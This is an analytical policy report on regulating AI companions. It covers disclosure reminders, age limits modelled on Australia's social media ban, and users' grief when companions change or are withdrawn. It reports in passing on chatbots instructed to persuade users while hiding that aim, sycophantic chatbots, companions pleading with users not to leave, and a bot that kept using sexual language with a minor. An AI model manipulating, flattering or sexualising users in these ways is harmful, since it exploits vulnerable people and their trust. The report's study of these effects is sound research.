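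Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, a media researcher at Michigan State University, argued against mandatory reminders in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* on 18 February 2026. Their opinion paper draws on other studies and does not test reminders itself. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they dispute the laws' assumption that people will become less dependent on a chatbot if they remember that it can't feel. They argue that people with strong attachments to chatbots already know what they are talking to. In their earlier study of Replika, users formed long friendships and romances while fully aware that it was an AI.

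They then argue that this awareness may even strengthen the attachment. People confide in a chatbot because they expect it not to judge them or turn a whole school against them, and confiding makes people feel closer. A reminder could therefore encourage a user to reveal more to a company that doesn't have a therapist's legal duty of confidentiality.

Reminders may also hurt users. Li and Zhang, in *Finding Love in Algorithms*, analysed more than 35,000 screenshots and posts from a Replika forum and found bittersweet emotion in intimate exchanges. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo interpret this as comfort mixed with sadness that the companion isn't human. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of relational risks in AI companionship, felt sad about "venting to an AI because it feels like I have no one else". A reminder at that moment would repeat the painful thought.

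Their most serious concern is that a user who is told the companion doesn't exist in this reality might try to leave this reality. Campos-Castillo cites a young person whose final message before suicide expressed a wish to join the chatbot. She also told Higley about two teenagers who had repeatedly written "I will shift" in their notebooks, a phrase from an online community devoted to moving to other realities. She acknowledged that other distress might explain both the chatbot use and the wish to shift. Nothing indicates that a reminder prompted either case. Laestadius's Replika research offers closer evidence, because some users felt suicidal after their companion behaved erratically and broke the illusion. But a sudden change in a companion's behavior is a much bigger shock than a line of text from the company.

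The claim that people can love what they know to be a machine is well supported, but the claim about confiding is less so. If users already know the companion is an AI, a reminder gives them no new reason to trust it, so the reminder could only work by bringing that fact to mind.

An experiment with 334 German university students also counts against it. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had each student exchange answers to increasingly personal questions with a partner. The partner's answers came from an AI or from a person who had written them earlier. The researchers told students at random that the partner was human or an AI. Students who believed it was an AI felt less close to it (3.72 on a nine-step scale, against 4.17 for those who believed it was human) and wrote shorter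 answers. They did not use a larger share of self-revealing words.

Even so, closeness increased by about a point during the exchange among students who thought they were talking to an AI, so the label reduced the bond without preventing it. The exchange was also with a stranger and lasted about 15 minutes, and the study excluded anyone with mental health problems, so it can't rule out the effect that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear in isolated people.

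### What happens when a chatbot carries a label

The best test of a plain AI label took place in the last week of July 2026, just before the European Union's disclosure duty took effect. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk with the same chatbot, which argued for one of 60 policies in each conversation. One group saw no notice. A second saw a card before the conversation and a banner throughout it, both stating that the chatbot was an AI. The third group's card also said that the chatbot had been instructed to change their opinion and conceal this aim, and it quoted the instructions.

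| Notice | Participants | Average shift towards the policy, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| None | 509 | 12.6 |
| Partner is an AI | 494 | 13.1 |
| Partner is an AI with instructions to persuade | 497 | 6.3 |

The AI label made no meaningful difference to persuasion, and the data rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. It didn't make people feel noticeably colder towards the chatbot either. Of those who saw only the AI label, 98% remembered it. But at least 98% of the group without a label also knew they had talked to an AI, so people learned almost nothing new from the label. They did learn something new from the disclosure of intent, which halved the chatbot's persuasive effect.

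Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, studied conversations closer to companionship. They asked 2,610 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives, such as having excluded someone, with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect on anything they measured. Two stronger banners warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and one added that this could damage relationships and wellbeing. Both slightly reduced people's trust in the chatbot and how likely they said they were to use it again. Neither made people feel less cared for, less sure that they were in the right, or more willing to repair the relationship with the other person.

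The stronger warnings may have failed because they were vague. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's card named the exact opinion that the chatbot would promote. A user who reads that a chatbot "may agree" can still assume that it is right this time. Praise may also be harder to discount than an argument about tax. Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier research in which flattery influenced people who recognised it as insincere.

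The result for the plain label probably applies to companionship, because most people with an AI companion also know they are talking to an AI. Disclosing intent is much less certain to help them, because the British participants had only one short conversation with a political campaign and no relationship to lose. A companion influences its user more through affection and agreement than through evidence, so the study of personal conflicts is a better guide.

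A similar notice for companions might reveal that the company had instructed a character to ask users not to leave, which could help someone see the pleading as a sales technique. But if the pleading comes from the model's training or the user's own role-play, there may be no instruction to reveal. Disclosing intent also made the British participants rate the chatbot five points colder on a 100-point scale. That loss would matter more to someone with no other company.

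### Three hours in ten-minute pieces

New York's three-hour rule applies to "continuing" interactions, but doesn't specify how long a break must be to end one. Suppose a man opens his companion app twelve times between 8 a.m. and 10 p.m., for ten minutes each time. He sees the opening notice only in the morning, because it is required just once a day. If every return counts as a new interaction, he never reaches three hours and sees no other notice that day, although he has talked to the companion for two hours. If the whole day counts as one continuing interaction, the app must remind him at 11 a.m., 2 p.m., 5 p.m. and 8 p.m.

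On the first reading, even very heavy use may not trigger the reminder. A woman who talks for two hours and fifty minutes, stops for dinner and then talks for the same length of time would spend almost six hours with her companion and see one notice.

Few people seem likely to reach three hours at a stretch. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a four-week trial of ChatGPT, participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28. Most had never used a companion app, so devoted users may talk for much longer. But the ten companion users in *RealCompanion* (2026) sent 12,795 messages over 430 days of use, or about 30 a day, which would take half an hour at a minute per message.

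A few people talk to their companions for far longer than most. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) analysed 47 conversation records donated by Replika users. The median length was 30 turns, but a few very long records raised the average to 564. A three-hour reminder targets users like these, who may need it most. In *RealCompanion*, the companion started the exchange on 217 of the 430 days, so a limit on unprompted messages might affect far more days than the reminder does.

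Reminders based on total minutes per day would also reach people who chat in short sessions. But if reminders appear more often, users might soon stop noticing them. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of warnings shown to people as they use ChatGPT or Claude, cites evidence that people pay less attention to security warnings the more often they see them, and that interruptions can increase stress.

Frei and Sparzynski suggest considering reminders only during emotional or intimate conversations. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think a reminder is most dangerous when a lonely user is seeking support, which often happens in those same conversations. Nobody has compared reminders given during these conversations with reminders given at other times in a companion app.

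### The case for keeping reminders

A notice costs a company almost nothing, so it could be worth requiring even if it helps very few people. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 1% to 2% of participants did not say that they had talked to an AI. Some of them may have answered carelessly, but if 1% of a service's 20 million users were truly mistaken, that would be 200,000 people. Confusion is also probably more common among the public than in an attentive survey panel.

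A notice is less likely to help once a user's confusion has become a delusion. Dohnány et al. describe a feedback loop in which a chatbot's tendencies and a vulnerable person's biases reinforce each other. A man convinced that his companion is an imprisoned woman could take the notice as proof that the company is silencing her.

Children may benefit more than adults from these reminders. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed 284 pairs of parents and children aged 11 to 15 two conversations between a chatbot and a pupil whose classmates had ignored their ideas. In one, the chatbot told the pupil "I care" and promised always to listen. In the other, it mentioned that AI has no feelings and gave similar advice in a more neutral tone. The children rated the second chatbot as less human-like (3.30 out of 5, against 4.03) and felt less close to it (2.83 against 3.62). Kim and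 colleagues conclude that the two seemed similarly helpful, though the average helpfulness ratings (3.88 and 4.29) differed by more than the trust ratings did.

The children only read these conversations. The chatbots differed in tone as well as in what they disclosed, so the reminder may not explain the result. Children who preferred the warmer chatbot had worse relationships with family and friends, and more stress and anxiety. The children most at risk of dependence may therefore be the least likely to want a companion that says it has no feelings.

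The case is strongest for banning chatbots from claiming to be human, which Laestadius also supports. When Kleinert and colleagues passed off an AI's answers to personal questions as a student's, participants felt closer to the AI than to real students (4.48 against 3.85). A company could exploit that closeness by hiding that its companion is an AI. A companion that answers truthfully when asked whether it is human also avoids interrupting users who already know it isn't. Utah requires mental health chatbots to answer this question truthfully.

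Repeated reminders might also help by interrupting long sessions, whatever the user believes about the companion. *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*, the governor's announcement as republished by Flack Broadcasting, lists the notices under "Interrupt extended use". A pause might prompt someone to go to bed, though the experiments on labels did not test this. But a message suggesting a break could do the same without reminding a lonely person that the companion is an AI.

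### A trial that would settle the matter

No one appears to have published a trial of repeated reminders in a companion app. A good trial would randomly assign people who already use such an app to four groups. All would see a notice when they first open the app each day. The first group would see nothing more, and the second would get New York's reminder every three hours. The third would get a reminder that the companion is an AI after every 30 minutes of total daily use. The fourth would get a suggestion to take a break at the same intervals, with no mention of AI. Comparing the last two groups would separate the effect of the information from the effect of the interruption.

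Researchers would measure emotional dependence, loneliness and time with other people at the start, after three months and after a year. They would also ask users about their mood shortly after some of the reminders, and ask the first group at matching times. The provider's logs would show whether people stopped talking or confided more. The trial would have to take place where no law requires reminders, since withholding them from the first group would otherwise be illegal.

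Each group needs roughly 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d² people, where d is the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. For d = 0.15, the threshold that Ibrahim and colleagues used, each group needs about 700 people. Many would drop out. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), only 439 of 1,182 Character.AI users (37%) completed a second survey about a year after the first. With similar losses, each group would need about 1,900 people at the start, and the whole trial about 7,500.

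A trial of 7,500 people would be nearly eight times as large as the one by Fang and colleagues, which had 981, but a large provider could easily recruit that many. It would still be too small to detect an effect on suicide, because at the worldwide rate fewer than one death a year would be expected among 7,500 people. The trial would have to measure suicidal thoughts instead.

Laestadius told Kokal that ethical approval for a trial would be hard to get, because the people who matter most are in crisis, and that the companies hold the data. Independent clinicians would need the power to stop the trial if distress increased in any group, and the provider would have to agree in advance to publish the results, whatever they were. If the break message reduced dependence as much as the AI reminder did, and lonely users felt worse only after the AI reminder, legislators would have good reason to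 keep the break message and drop the repeated AI reminder.

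## Do age limits keep minors away from harmful companions?

Unlike a reminder that a companion is an AI, an age limit could keep children from talking to it at all, but only if the provider can tell which users are children. Australia's ban on social media accounts for people under 16 is the largest test of whether companies can do this, and whether they will. Three months later, most children who had accounts before the ban still had at least one, often because the platform hadn't asked their age.

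### How providers establish age

Age assurance means any method of establishing a user's age. Every method lets some children through and stops some adults.

| Method | What the provider relies on | Why a child may pass | Why an adult may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | The birth date a user types | The date is false | Typing error |
| Document or bank check | Identification or a bank record | The document belongs to someone else | Has no document, or won't show it |
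| Face estimation | Software's guess from a photo or video | Looks older than the limit | Looks younger than the limit |
| Age inference | How the person uses the account | The software is slow to notice | Behaves like a teenager |
| Device signal | The age range set on a phone or computer | The device belongs to an adult | The device has the wrong age |

Self-declaration is the cheapest and weakest way to check age, and a false age carries forward as the child gets older. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a progress report on the Australian limit, gives the example of a 12-year-old who signs up as 14. Two years later the account lists the child, now 14, as 16, so the platform has no apparent reason to ask again.

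Face estimation can check a user's age without revealing who they are. An Australian government trial found it effective for people well above or below an age limit, but it makes more mistakes about people close to the limit. *From Phreaking to Sneaking* (Nansen, Sandberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that American government tests of face-analysis software found differences between demographic groups, some of them related to skin tone. Requiring users to look 21 to pass a limit of 18 can let fewer children through, but more young adults would then have to prove their age with a document.

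Age inference doesn't require users to submit a photograph, but on some social media platforms it took months to flag a child with high confidence. A companion may have better evidence than a social network, since a child who talks to it every night will probably mention school. But an adult playing a schoolgirl in a story might mention school too, and the software would have to distinguish that adult from a child.

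eSafety advises companies to combine methods and to ask for a stronger one, such as a bank check, when they have reason to doubt a weaker one. Some platforms instead let a user whom somebody had reported as under-age repeat the face check that the user had already passed.

### What a 90% check would do

Suppose a companion app has 10,000 users, of whom 2,000 are minors, and checks everyone's age once. The check catches 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 10% of the adults as minors. It stops 1,800 minors, misses 200, and requires 800 of the 8,000 adults to prove their age some other way. Almost a third of the people it flags are adults. If only 1,000 of the users were minors, the same check would flag 900 minors and 900 adults.

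The 200 missed minors would mostly be the older ones. If half of the minors are 16 or 17, the check might catch 81% of that half and 99% of the younger half. It would still catch 90% overall, but 190 of the 200 minors it missed would be 16 or 17. Missing a 17-year-old is less alarming than missing a 12-year-old, though Adam Raine was 16.

How a company uses the check can matter more than how accurate it is.

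| How the app uses the check | Minors stopped | Minors missed | Adults wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks everyone once | 1,800 | 200 | 800 |
| Checks two-thirds of users once | 1,200 | 800 | 533 |
| Checks everyone, with up to five attempts | 1,181 | 819 | Almost none |

The last row assumes that every attempt has an independent 10% chance of a mistake. Real software tends to give similar results for the same face, so fewer minors would get through and more adults would remain locked out. Some repeat attempts are reasonable, because an adult may have taken a bad photograph. According to eSafety, good practice is to allow no more than five, but some platforms allowed ten or more.

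### Australia's limit on social media

Since 10 December 2025, platforms including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to stop Australians under 16 from having accounts. Children and parents face no penalty. Platforms told eSafety that they had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December. The number of children affected is smaller, because many had several accounts and some of the accounts were inactive.

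*Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, *BMJ*, 2026) surveyed 408 adolescents shortly before the age limit began and again three months later. More than 85% of those under 16 were still using the restricted platforms, mostly through their own accounts. Of these users, 66% had encountered an age check. In the most common check, they only had to state their age.

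Daily social media use fell from 78% to 69% among those aged 14 or 15, and rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 or over. An effective limit could produce that pattern, but the study's main test couldn't confirm that the limit worked. The test compared adolescents just under 16 with those just over 16, who should be similar except that the law applies only to the younger group. Only 87 participants were close enough to 16 to be included in the analysis of daily use. The estimated effect was a fall of 5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 92 points to a rise of 83, so the result is compatible with both no effect and a very large reduction.

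The official evaluation, eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), had a larger sample. It surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 in November and December 2025, and again in March and April 2026. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, but the share who had used one in the previous four weeks, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. About 13% of the children had an account only in the first survey, 5% only in the second, and 37% in both, so roughly seven in ten of the original account holders still had at least one.

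The children's sleep, wellbeing and time with friends did not measurably change, but so few had lost access that this is weak evidence of whether losing it would help them. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026) also note in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* that earlier research has found only small associations between social media and adolescent mental health. Even a well-enforced limit might therefore have only a modest effect.

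An earlier eSafety survey of parents suggested a larger drop in account ownership, from 49.7% to 31.3%. The two surveys are not directly comparable because the earlier one covered children aged 8 to 15, but some parents may also have been wrong about whether their children had accounts. Among children in the official evaluation who had used social media in the previous four weeks, the share whose parents didn't know rose from 23.3% to 33.3%. Some of those parents may have assumed that the law had worked, and some children may have become more secretive. Either way, parents are less likely to notice if a child runs into trouble.

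Later evidence suggests that enforcement remained weak. AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026) reports a commercial survey from June in which only 31% of children had ever had a face scan, and almost half of those said they had passed as over 16. The survey deserves less weight than the official evaluation because few details of its method are available. eSafety had hoped to decide by the middle of the year whether to act against any of five platforms, but its investigations were still open at the end of July. By then the government planned to double the maximum fine to A$99 million, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026).

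### How children keep their accounts

Most children who kept an account didn't need a complicated workaround. eSafety asked 357 of them why they still had one and allowed more than one answer. Half said a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, 37% had an account that already listed them as 16 or over, and 18% said an age check had got their age wrong. About 11% had help from a parent, and only 7% had used a VPN.

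Companies could fix much of this by checking every user's age. Amrit Kaur Purba, who wrote a commentary on the *BMJ* study, concluded that "legislating a restriction is not the same as enforcing one", according to Psychiatric News' *Despite Australia's Ban, Youth Still Use Social Media Daily*. But more children might use workarounds once platforms check ages more strictly, because few have needed one until now.

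Nansen and colleagues studied how children respond when a platform does check their age. Between December 2025 and February 2026, they held five focus groups with 15 children aged 12 to 16, who widely considered the age limit unfair and ineffective. The children experimented to learn how the checks worked and where they failed, and shared what they found with one another. They were mostly trying to keep their accounts, not to protest. Nansen and colleagues compare them to the "phone phreaks" of the 1960s, who did the same with the telephone network's weak points.

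The study had only 15 participants, recruited through school newsletters, so it can't show how common this is. It does suggest that when one child finds a weakness, a whole class may soon know about it. A child who hides a companion from classmates would find it harder to ask them for help, but could still ask strangers online.

### What carries over to companions

A teenager who loses Snapchat may also lose a group of friends, or even a way to swap shifts at work, as one child told eSafety. An AI companion doesn't depend on other people using it, so a child who can't use one loses fewer practical things and has less reason to get round the limit for the sake of friends. But the companion also stays just as attractive when everyone else leaves. One teenager told eSafety that being without social media felt less like missing out now that more friends were without it too, but a lonely 14-year-old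 who talks to a character at night would get no such relief if classmates stopped.

Under-age users are harder to find on AI companions than on social media because their conversations are private. Anyone who sees a social media account can report that its owner is 13, although some platforms asked parents for a lawyer's letter to prove that they were the child's parents. A companion's provider has to rely on what the child says and on its own checks.

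An account limit could work better on companions than on video platforms in one respect. The social media law lets children watch videos without logging in, and many do. A companion that remembers its user generally needs an account, so a child without an account would lose much of what makes the companion feel like a relationship.

The number of companion apps is a greater obstacle. eSafety concentrated on ten social media platforms, issued 23 legal notices to them, and still needed many months to investigate five. Companion providers are more numerous and often tiny, and Reuters found many of them unprepared a week before Australia's codes took effect. Character.AI, the most popular app, ended open-ended chat for minors, but they may be able to find another app with one search. A determined teenager could also run a downloaded model on a home computer, where no provider checks ages. Few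 12-year-olds have the equipment or patience for this, so it weakens an age limit mainly for older teenagers.

Pornography sites may be a closer comparison to AI companions than social media is, since people use them privately and can choose among many. Barnes and colleagues cite evidence that access to such sites fell by 30% to 50% in the United Kingdom after age checks began. But VPN subscriptions surged, in some cases by more than 1,000%. A VPN can make a visitor appear to be in another country, so some of the people who seemed to leave may have kept visiting. The cited fall also doesn't separate children from adults. Still, it suggests that an age limit can reduce access to private services if the sites check ages.

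### Whether children moved to AI

Neither Australian study found that limits on social media pushed children towards AI companions. eSafety recorded no significant change in how often children used AI chatbots, assistants or companions. In the *BMJ* study, 23% to 40% of participants, depending on age, said they were spending less time with AI companions, while 8% to 12% said they were spending more.

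Both results are weak evidence about companions. eSafety's question combined them with homework tools. If 4% of the 803 children had used a companion in the previous four weeks, the rate found in eSafety's separate chatbot survey, only about 32 would have been users, and their use could have doubled without changing the average much. In the *BMJ* figures, implausibly many participants reported cutting down on companions, given how few children use them. Some were probably thinking of ChatGPT, or had never used a companion and chose "less" anyway.

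These studies measure the side effects of an age limit on social media, not the effect of one on companions. The best baseline for measuring that effect is eSafety's chatbot survey of 1,950 children, conducted in February and March 2026, around the time Australia's codes took effect. But Character.AI had already ended open-ended chat for minors, so the survey can't show how many children used companions before that decision.

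A second survey of the same size could detect a fall in recent use from 4% to 2%, but detecting a fall to 3% would take about 5,300 children in each survey, assuming simple random samples. Researchers could also test the age checks directly by trying to open accounts as 14-year-olds on many apps and recording how far they get. This method wouldn't rely on children to admit what they use.

### The argument that age limits take years

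Supporters of age limits reply that a three-month trial is too short, because a limit works partly by changing what families expect. Shepparton News quotes Australia's communications minister, Anika Wells, as saying that cultural change "is going to take time". iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026) reports that the government compared the limit to a minimum drinking age. Barnes and colleagues think the full effects may not be evident for a decade. They expect children under about eight to benefit most, because they have not yet formed a social media habit.

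On this view, much of the law's effect comes from the social norm it creates. Some beliefs have already changed. The share of children who said that most people their age use social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%, and the share who thought those without it were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. The share of parents who thought accounts were common among their child's peers fell from 73.4% to 60.0%, and the share who felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed fell from 22.6% to 17.3%.

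These are mostly what Bicchieri calls empirical expectations, or beliefs about what other people do. A parent who thinks most of the class has an account finds it hard to refuse. But children's estimates of how many of their peers use social media fell more than actual use did. A norm based on this mistake could collapse when children find out that their friends never left. eSafety also warns that publicity and court cases abroad may have changed these beliefs, since few children had experienced an effective ban.

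There is less evidence that people have changed their views on what children ought to do. After three months, children said the right age for a social media account was 13.6 on average, close to the old minimum of 13 on most platforms. Parents said it was about 15. eSafety had not asked this question before the limit began, so it can't tell whether either view had changed. Parental support for the limit stayed at about 68%.

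Lessig points out that a website, unlike a shopkeeper, can't see that a customer is a child, which weakens the comparison with drinking. Families' habits may change with time, but a platform that has not yet asked its users how old they are has little excuse for waiting.

In one respect, a norm against companions is easier to establish than one against social media. Only 8% of Australian children had ever used a companion, so a law would need to preserve the usual behaviour instead of reversing it. That argument is weaker in the United States, where most teenagers have tried a companion by Common Sense Media's broader definition. In any country, a child who believes that nobody else has a companion, and that having one is against the rules, may also be more reluctant to tell an adult when something goes wrong. During eSafety's consultations, people worried that children would not report abuse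 if they could lose their accounts by doing so, so eSafety promised not to tell platforms about individual children who complain.

The argument from norms can be tested in late 2027, when eSafety plans to survey the same children again. Those who were 10 when the limit began will then be 12, and should be much less likely to have accounts than 12-year-olds were in 2025. If they are just as likely to have accounts, even though platforms have started to check ages properly, the norm will not have formed.

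### A ban or a safer version

A provider that identifies a minor can refuse access or offer a restricted companion that avoids romance and sexual role-play and doesn't plead with the user to stay. New York, California and the Australian amendment on emotional dependence allow restricted companions, while the US federal GUARD Act would require providers to refuse access.

The check makes the same mistakes under either policy. In the earlier example, 200 minors pass as adults and get the full version whether the company bans the other 1,800 or offers them a restricted companion. The policies differ in what the 1,800 do next. Suppose 30% of them would move to an app with no checks after a ban, but only 10% would if they could keep a restricted companion.

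| Policy | Minors with an unrestricted companion | Minors with a restricted companion | Minors with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 740 | 0 | 1,260 |
| Safer version | 380 | 1,620 | 0 |

The safer version keeps 360 more minors away from unrestricted companions than a ban would, but leaves 1,620 with a restricted one. It does less harm overall if the restricted companion carries less than about 22% (360/1,620) of the risk of an unrestricted one. Nobody has measured these rates, and the answer depends heavily on them. If a ban drove only 15% of the minors to other apps, the restricted companion would have to carry less than about 6% of the risk. The calculation also leaves out any benefit from the restricted companion and any distress among minors who lose a companion.

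A ban therefore makes more sense for young children, who are less able to find another app and might still be misled by a restricted companion. A 17-year-old can easily find another app and will soon be allowed to use the adult version, so a safer version is more useful at that age than a ban. It could also give teenagers less reason to lie about their age, if they find it worth using.

Neither policy protects minors whom the age check misclassifies as adults. Their protection depends on the safeguards in the adult version, which is a reason to require crisis protocols for every user, not only those the provider believes to be children.

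## What happens to users when a companion is restricted or withdrawn

An age limit that works will separate some children from companions they already rely on. Adults can lose a companion too, when a law, a lawsuit or public criticism leads a provider to change or close its product. They may grieve the loss even if the restriction was justified.

### Grief after an update

In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) asked 320 users of AI companions to imagine that their app had just updated. They randomly assigned participants to read either that the companion was the same as before or that it had turned cold and rejected their attempts to spend time together. On a 100-point scale of mourning, the average was 8 for the unchanged companion and 51 for the cold one. When participants also read that they could return to the original companion, the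 average was lower for the cold companion, at 39. It was higher for the unchanged one, at 16, perhaps because the offer made people suspect a hidden change.

This is good evidence that a colder companion causes distress, though people may misjudge how they would feel about a real loss. In a separate survey, 120 Replika users expected to mourn their companion (64 out of 100) less than a pet (75) but more than a favourite brand (47). They expected to be about as disappointed at losing Replika as at losing a favourite app, but to mourn Replika more, so the expected grief seems to go beyond annoyance at losing a useful product.

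In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company behind Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that children could reach sexual content. The company then removed erotic role-play without warning for everyone, including adults in other countries. Companions that used to flirt now answered sexual messages with "let's change the subject". Some users wrote of heartbreak and rejection, and Reddit moderators posted links to suicide hotlines. Seven weeks after the order, the company let people who had signed up before February restore the old version.

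De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023. The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points after the change, whereas in the same weeks of 2022 it had fallen by one point. Posts with words suggesting mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total. The daily number of posts quadrupled, so upset users may have posted more often. But the researchers read 100 posts that their software had labelled sad, and in 60 of them the writer linked the sadness to changes in Replika.

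The team has since compared this episode with OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o by GPT-5 in August 2025. According to Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, their paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* covers 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each update. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forums and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forums. Among posts expressing the loss of an attachment, about 20% on the Replika forums and 15% on the ChatGPT forums also mentioned mental health, with phrases such as "can't cope". *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that, on both apps, people who wrote about the chatbot as an attachment figure more often showed signs of poor mental health and a wish to have the old version back.

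ChatGPT users reacted less strongly than Replika users, possibly because OpenAI had advertised its update in advance and Replika had not. But Replika is sold as a companion and ChatGPT as an assistant, so the people on the Replika forums probably had more to lose. The comparison can't separate these explanations.

### Nineteen disruptions compared

Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, identified 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026 when a provider changed, restricted or ended a companion. Safety, regulation or the demands of outsiders such as app stores contributed to 15 of them. Commercial or organisational decisions contributed to 11, and ordinary product development to five. (One event had two causes.)

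The researchers had enough data to analyse 19 of these events, using 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before each event to 14 days after. They used software to detect signs of distress in each message. They allowed for each forum's earlier trend, and for wider changes in mood on forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa.

At the start of an average disruption, the odds that a message expressed anxiety rose by 10%, stress by 6% and suicidal thoughts by 12%. The estimate for suicidal thoughts is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 1% fall to a 25% rise. The odds of a message expressing stress then fell by about 0.4% a day relative to the earlier trend. If that continued, the initial rise in stress would disappear after about 15 days, just beyond the end of the data.

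When a provider removed something users' relationships with their companions depended on, such as a particular model or romantic conversation, the odds of suicidal language rose to a level 46% higher than after milder changes. The odds of loneliness were 49% higher when the provider offered no practical help with the transition, such as a way to save conversations. These comparisons rest on only 19 events, and the researchers chose most of the milder changes partly because users had complained about them. The figures also describe forum posts, so they can't show how many people became suicidal.

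### Losing GPT-4o twice

When OpenAI cut off most users' access to GPT-4o, thousands of people campaigned under the hashtag #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyses 1,482 of their posts, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"*. According to Do and colleagues' summary of the result, people wanted the model back both because they relied on it for practical tasks and because they saw it as an irreplaceable companion. OpenAI soon restored it for paying users.

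OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, partly because its potential harms were hard to reduce, according to Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI’s new normal*. Users who had welcomed the model's return in August lost it a second time. OpenAI said it had given newer models some of GPT-4o's warmth, but four people with AI companions told Semafor that some users were mourning the loss.

Users may stay distressed for longer when they don't know whether a loss is permanent. For *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) read about 800 posts from forums about AI companions. People who thought a change was reversible tended to keep trying to repair the companion. One user repeatedly loaded old conversations into a chatbot, knowing that the companion would "glitch, and die again", and described this as an addiction. People who considered the loss final more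 often reflected on it and moved on, although the researchers also list repair attempts among people who believed their companion had died permanently.

Users who ended the relationship themselves seemed to find it easier to move on, even when they were very attached. One user, whose companion had helped them realise they were transgender, left because they wanted to live that life offline. But people who choose to leave may already be more ready to leave than people whose companion disappears.

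### Teenagers and the Character.AI cut-off

Character.AI ended open-ended chats for teenagers in November 2025 under pressure from lawsuits and regulators. It gave them about four weeks' notice and limited their daily chat time until then. Poonsiriwong and colleagues thought the ban was needed, but report that several users experienced it as "absolute hell". Teenagers who felt relieved or hardly noticed had less reason to post about it.

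What a teenager lost depended on how they had used the characters. Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026), in *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, studied Character.AI's official Discord community, mostly between December 2024 and March 2025, before the cut-off. They analysed 4,172 introductions, half of them from people who said they were 13 to 17, and 148 other posts by minors. They identified three purposes: restoration (seeking comfort or relief), exploration (including writing stories and testing what a character will do) and transformation (working out who one is). The same teenager might do all three. One 14-year-old used some characters for role-play and others "to rant and vent", and sometimes just created chaos with them.

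Of the members under 18, 59% had created at least one character. Some used the app to develop stories for Wattpad, a site for self-published fiction. The video and story tools that minors kept might suit these writers, but would do little for someone who came for comfort. Because the sample consisted of enthusiasts, it can't show how many teenagers came to write and how many came for comfort. Not all enthusiasts favoured unrestricted access. In a community poll of about 4,000 people, 57% chose 17 as the minimum age for using Character.AI unsupervised.

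For *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (September 2026), Namvarpour, Chang and Razi collected posts from 260 Reddit communities and used a language model to find those probably written by 13- to 17-year-olds. From these, they drew 17,053 quotations by 3,523 people. One person wrote that an app had helped them manage their mental health, but they could no longer use it because they were a minor. Namvarpour and colleagues conclude that some users who had sought comfort experienced restriction as the loss of a way of coping, and wanted alternatives and time to adjust. Others supported sensible limits and a block on sexual material, but objected to losing the comfort and creative play as well.

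The same posts also contain strong reasons for restriction. One user had given up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people, and another had a panic attack on waking to find the site unavailable. A third told a bot they were under age, and it kept using sexual language. For a teenager who panics during an outage, a sudden ban could be dangerous, but so could letting the dependence grow. The study can't show how common these experiences are, because the researchers inferred the writers' ages and selected posts about attachment and overuse.

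### The personas that disappeared in China

When China's rules on AI companions took effect in July 2026, they affected far larger companies. Caixin Global's *China’s First AI Companion Rules to Curb Addiction, Protect Minors* (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance disabled persona features in their chatbots. Someone who had spent a year shaping an AI partner's personality could still use the assistant, but without that persona.

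No study seems to have examined how these users reacted yet, and Do and colleagues' list of disruptions ends two months earlier. Western experience suggests that some of them grieved. They may also have moved to the smaller apps that kept running. Researchers could still interview people from the Chinese communities that earlier studies of AI romance drew on, though memories of the first few weeks will already be fading.

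### Whether the harm lasts

Short-term grief after the loss of a companion is well documented, but nobody has shown whether it leads to lasting harm. After Replika's update, the share of negative posts stayed high on all but one day for nearly a month, at which point the data end. The study by Do and colleagues ended after two weeks. None of these studies followed the same people long enough to learn whether they recovered, found another companion or became ill.

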